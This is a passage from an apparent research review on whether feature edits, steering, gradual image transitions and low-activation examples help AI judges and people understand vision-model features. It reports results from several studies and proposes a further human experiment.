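Gu and colleagues used a version of the reference-and-query task to test whether the edits help. They took photographs from four datasets (the bird datasets NABirds and CUB, a car dataset and ImageNet) and trained sparse autoencoders on two encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. For each of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder, they picked 1,000 features at random, after excluding those that were active too often, almost never or too much on the background.

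Each feature had five pairs of test images. The encoder represented the two images in a pair as more alike than 99% of random pairs, but one image activated the feature less than 15% as strongly as the other. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Terra received an explanation of the feature and predicted which image would activate it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

The table shows the judge's accuracy in percent. "Text" means one-sentence descriptions that the same model wrote from the top examples, "edits" means the decoded images with less and more of the feature, and "low" means real images with low activations.

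| Dataset and encoder | Text | Top | Top + edits | Top + low | Top + low + edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
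| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding edits to the top examples improved accuracy in seven of the eight settings, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. In the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 71.4%. Adding low-activation images instead raised accuracy in all eight, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. For birds and cars, edits added 1.5 points on average and low-activation images added 6.0.

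With 5,000 pairs in each setting, chance could easily shift the difference between two scores by a point. A gain of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence on its own, but scores rose in all six comparisons for birds and cars, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The edits added nearly as much when the judge already had low-activation images, an average of 1.4 points for birds and cars. Gu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of evidence are largely complementary.

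If we assume that the judge guessed whenever it couldn't identify the answer, top examples let it identify the answer for about 33% of the NABirds pairs with DINOv3. Adding edits raised that share to 36%, adding low-activation images raised it to 46%, and adding both raised it to 50%.

Gu and colleagues suggest that ImageNet benefits less because its categories are so different that the right image is easier to pick anyway. This could explain a small gain but not a fall of 3.3 points. The low-activation images may also be less informative in ImageNet, where one could show something as unrelated as a bus. In a bird collection, a low-activation image shows another bird, so the contrast draws attention to a detail such as the tail.

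Every pair in the task combines a clearly active image with a nearly inactive one. In this respect, the task is easier than the harder tests that Zimmermann and colleagues gave to people. The results therefore don't show whether edits help a viewer compare two moderate activations, which people did badly when they had seen only extremes.

### How much of the gain comes from the edits?

Each addition to the explanation gave the judge more pictures as well as a different kind of picture. None of the five explanations included extra top examples, or edits along a random direction, in place of the edits. Either comparison would have shown how much of the gain came from the number of pictures alone.

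How the researchers marked the active patches also mattered. They normally placed a coloured overlay on each top example, with red for the strongest activations. In a smaller test with 200 features, they compared the overlay with outlines around the active patches.

| How the active region was marked | Top | Top + edits |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 67.0% | 70.5% |
| Coloured overlay | 70.6% | 72.1% |

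Switching from outlines to overlays helped about as much as adding edits to the outlined images. The edits helped less with overlays, perhaps because edits and overlays both show the viewer where to look.

The overlay may not have appeared in every condition. Gu and colleagues describe it as part of the top examples, but they don't mention it in their instructions to the judge for the combination of top and low-activation images. If it was missing there, the low-activation images helped more than the main table suggests, and some of the final gain credited to the edits came from restoring the overlay.

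The researchers also checked whether the judge was relying on visual similarity. They had a model describe each set of images in one sentence, and the judge worked from that sentence alone. Adding edits to the top examples raised the judge's accuracy from 62.9% to 64.7%. When the set already included low-activation images, adding edits left accuracy at about 67%, whereas a judge who saw the images improved from 69.4% to 72.9%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the limited amount of information one sentence can hold. The judge may instead have used the edited images mainly for visual matching, which a sentence doesn't allow. The test had only 1,000 pairs, so a two-point difference could be due to chance.

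The choice of features can matter more than the edits. For top examples with an overlay, accuracy was 70.6% in one of the smaller tests and 63.4% in another, although both used 200 features from NABirds and DINOv3. The samples presumably contained different features, so comparisons within one sample are more reliable than any single percentage.

A more basic problem is that a picture decoded with more of a feature does not always activate that feature more. When Gu and colleagues put the edited pictures back through the encoder, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random change. As they raised γ in steps from 0 to 4, the activation increased at every step in 63.1% of cases.

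So if a viewer sees a tail turn white and concludes that the feature responds to white tails, that conclusion relies on a picture that may not have the expected effect on the network. *LINE* (2026) describes related failures with a different tool, an image editor that follows written instructions. When asked to remove a concept from a unit's top images, the editor sometimes left it in place or changed something unrelated.

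A response curve would reveal failed edits, but the judge's instructions don't mention measured activations. Researchers could print the measured activation beside each edit or discard the failed edits, and then repeat the test. If failed edits are lowering the judge's accuracy, that accuracy should rise.

Edits worked more reliably for features that summarise the whole image, with 87.0% of changes in the intended direction. Gu and colleagues made these edits by combining the patch features that most affected the whole-image feature. They did not give these edits to the judge, so it is unknown whether more reliable edits also make better explanations.

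### An intervention without a picture

A language model can also use an intervention to explain a feature without seeing an edited image. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used models that connect an image encoder to a language model. They gave the encoder a blank white image, steered one feature by adding its direction at every position, and asked the language model to describe what it saw. In a second version, they also gave the model the feature's five top images while steering that feature.

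To score a description, they generated images from it and calculated how often one of these images activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3, with heatmaps on the top images, the score was 68% for steering alone, 79% for top images alone and 84% for both. The order was the same for InternVL3, the other model they tested.

Ferrando and colleagues also examined the 300 features for which descriptions from steering and from top images differed most in how well they matched the active regions. Steering often produced accurate descriptions of backgrounds, such as tangled thin branches, where the top images led the model to describe a bird on a branch. Given the top images with heatmaps, the model described an animal for 125 of the 300 features. Adding steering reduced this only to 116 in Gemma 3, so the top images still largely determined what the model wrote.

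Like Gu and colleagues, they found that an intervention adds useful information to top examples but is a poor replacement for them on most measures. The score again favours descriptions of what activates a feature strongly, so a description could score well without conveying anything about moderate activations.

### Gradual transitions and sorted examples

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) is the most informative study with people. It compared gradual transitions with a grid of examples sorted by a classifier's output. The study calls the grid a baseline, but the grid closely resembles the representative examples in the proposal for representative explanations, and the transitions resemble the proposal's interpolations.

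The researchers invented two kinds of animal, each made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs shifted inwards, and a Stretchy has that pair shifted outwards. In the training images, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, mainly when the leg position was ambiguous. Block shape was also related to the class, but background colour and posture were not.

The classifier was an invertible network, which means that its features z = φ(x) contain enough information to recover the image x exactly. It calculated its score as w·z + b. The researchers could therefore build a transition by moving the features along w and inverting the result:

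x(α) = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

Each step changes the score by α·(w·w). There is no separate generator, which largely avoids the problem of pictures that fail to produce the intended response.

Each participant saw one kind of explanation with 50 images. In the sorted grid, five columns ran from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other, with "unsure" in the middle. Each column covered a fifth of the scores and contained ten random examples. In the transition display, each row showed one animal gradually changing as the score changed. A third group saw concepts an algorithm had discovered, with the relevant regions highlighted.

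Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Sixt and colleagues collected responses from 240 people, 80 per group, and analysed 192 after excluding those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. The table gives the share of correct answers for the two displays of interest.

| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier? | Transitions (62 people) | Sorted grid (71 people) |
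|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 100% | 85.9% |
| Animal's colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background colour | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.441), although a study of this size could miss an advantage of a few points. People who saw the discovered concepts were right 32% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

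Although the totals were similar, the groups had different strengths. People who saw transitions found the colour bias much more often but were also more likely to think that the background mattered. These differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, though Sixt and colleagues had not planned to compare the groups by attribute.

The participants' written reasons help explain the results for colour. Many expected a relevant attribute to match the class in every image. One person who saw the grid dismissed colour because both kinds of animal included blue ones. A realistic collection of examples will nearly always include such exceptions, so viewers need to look for tendencies. Transitions made this easier because each animal's colour changed in a consistent direction.

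The background error came from a flaw in the transitions: the background colour shifted very slightly as the score changed, even though it had no consistent effect on the classifier. Sixt and colleagues measured the shifts with a second network and found that the value for the background changed by only 0.045 along a transition, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Twenty-one people still noticed the background shift, and 12 of them decided that the background was relevant.

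The measurements also show why a transition can be a poor guide to how much an attribute matters. Along the paths, block shape changed by 0.624 and the animal's colour by 0.440. But when the researchers varied each attribute separately, colour affected the score more, with a median change of 0.886 against 0.577 for shape. The legs, shape and colour all changed together along each path, so the pictures alone couldn't separate their effects. Participants only had to answer "relevant" or "irrelevant", so they didn't need to separate these effects to answer correctly.

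No participant saw both displays. If people shown both could score as well on each attribute as participants did with the better display for that attribute, they would average about 88%. That is an optimistic guess, because the two displays sometimes pointed to different answers and participants already found the task hard. No group saw only extreme examples, so the study doesn't show whether either display is better than the usual kind of explanation.

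### What people learn from morphing images

Showing gradual changes can be very effective for teaching people to tell two categories apart. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) tested this with monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look alike, and with simulated images of two types of black hole. The system finds the average difference between an encoder's codes for the two categories and applies it to a real image, while trying to preserve everything else.

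Three groups of ten people studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 new images. One group saw ordinary images from both categories. The other two watched videos of real images turning into edited ones, with the edits made by either the new system or the best older method.

| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Videos from an older method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
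| Videos from the new system | 90.8% | 87.8% |

The gains of 12 and 26 points are far larger than those in the other experiments. The groups were small, but the differences between the new videos and the ordinary images were statistically significant. The older method's videos gave no significant benefit, so motion alone was not enough, and the edits had to show the right differences.

However, the participants were learning the true categories, and the system made the videos without using a classifier's output. Someone explaining a unit wants to know which features the network responds to, and these may not be the ones that distinguish the true categories. The system also picked up accidental differences between categories. When it turned one species of wild grass into another, it changed the surroundings more than the plant because the two species grow in different climates.

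Studies of whether people understand a model better have found smaller effects. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists assessed 240 predictions from a neural network, half of them wrong. They saw each prediction once with heatmaps and once with a looping video that gradually removed the features that led to the prediction. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones.

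The videos raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on average. Their confidence in wrong predictions also rose, by 0.04, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The videos sometimes exposed a mistake. For example, when the network had confused an implanted port with a mass, the port shrank in the video, which showed the radiologist that the network had relied on it. The study had only two readers, too few to show how radiologists in general would respond.

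*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with 26 people, in which explanations highlighted the regions that would have to change for an image to belong to another class. Accuracy was 77.8% with these explanations and 71.1% without any, but the difference was not significant at the usual level. Other user studies don't measure understanding. In the study for *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), participants tried to tell one edited scan from two real ones. This tests realism well, but even a perfectly realistic edit can give people the wrong idea about the model.

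Some evidence from outside vision suggests that a range helps more than a single alternative. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment with tables of data, in which some people saw one alternative value that would change the model's decision and others saw a whole interval. Only the intervals significantly improved people's understanding compared with a control group, and people still had trouble reproducing the model's decisions. A number in a table is also much easier to vary by itself than part of an image, such as a muzzle or a patch of grass.

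### From these experiments to the full proposal

No study found so far has tested the full proposal, which is to show people real images from several activation bands together with realistic image transitions and a hidden unit's measured response curve. Gu and colleagues tested explanations of hidden features, but they used an AI judge, showed two edited versions of each top example, and included no images from the middle of the range. Sixt and colleagues tested people with either examples from the whole range or transitions, but they explained a classifier's output rather than a hidden unit.

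An output is probably easier to understand than a hidden unit. The participants knew the names of both animals and had watched a video about how they differ, so they could see each transition as a change from one known animal to the other. A hidden unit may have no nameable concept at either end of its range, and it may respond to several unrelated things. A smooth path between two of its images would then show only one of the ways its activation can change.

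An AI judge's results may not carry over to people. The judge can compare dozens of pictures without tiring, and it might miss a slight change in background colour that a person would notice and misinterpret. Low-activation images helped the judge in every setting, but in the study by Gondur and colleagues they helped people with models of brain cells and not with units in ResNet-50.

The type of network could also matter. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to predict where sparse autoencoder features would activate in new images. The features were consistently harder to interpret in self-supervised and foundation models than in models trained with labels. Gu and colleagues studied features from DINOv3, which is self-supervised, so people might find those features especially hard to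 interpret.

Artificial images like those of Sixt and colleagues would be a good starting point for a fuller test, because researchers can vary one attribute at a time, record how a hidden unit responds, and check people's explanations against those responses. They could extend the earlier proposed comparison of extreme examples with activation bands by adding a version of each with image paths. All four groups would see the same total number of pictures. Each person would predict the unit's activation for new images from the whole range, including combinations of attributes that appear on none of the paths.

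Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one new display with their sorted grid would cost about £1,400, so even four groups should be affordable. The most useful comparison would be between activation bands with and without paths. If replacing real examples with paths didn't improve predictions, there would be little reason for the extra effort of generating them.
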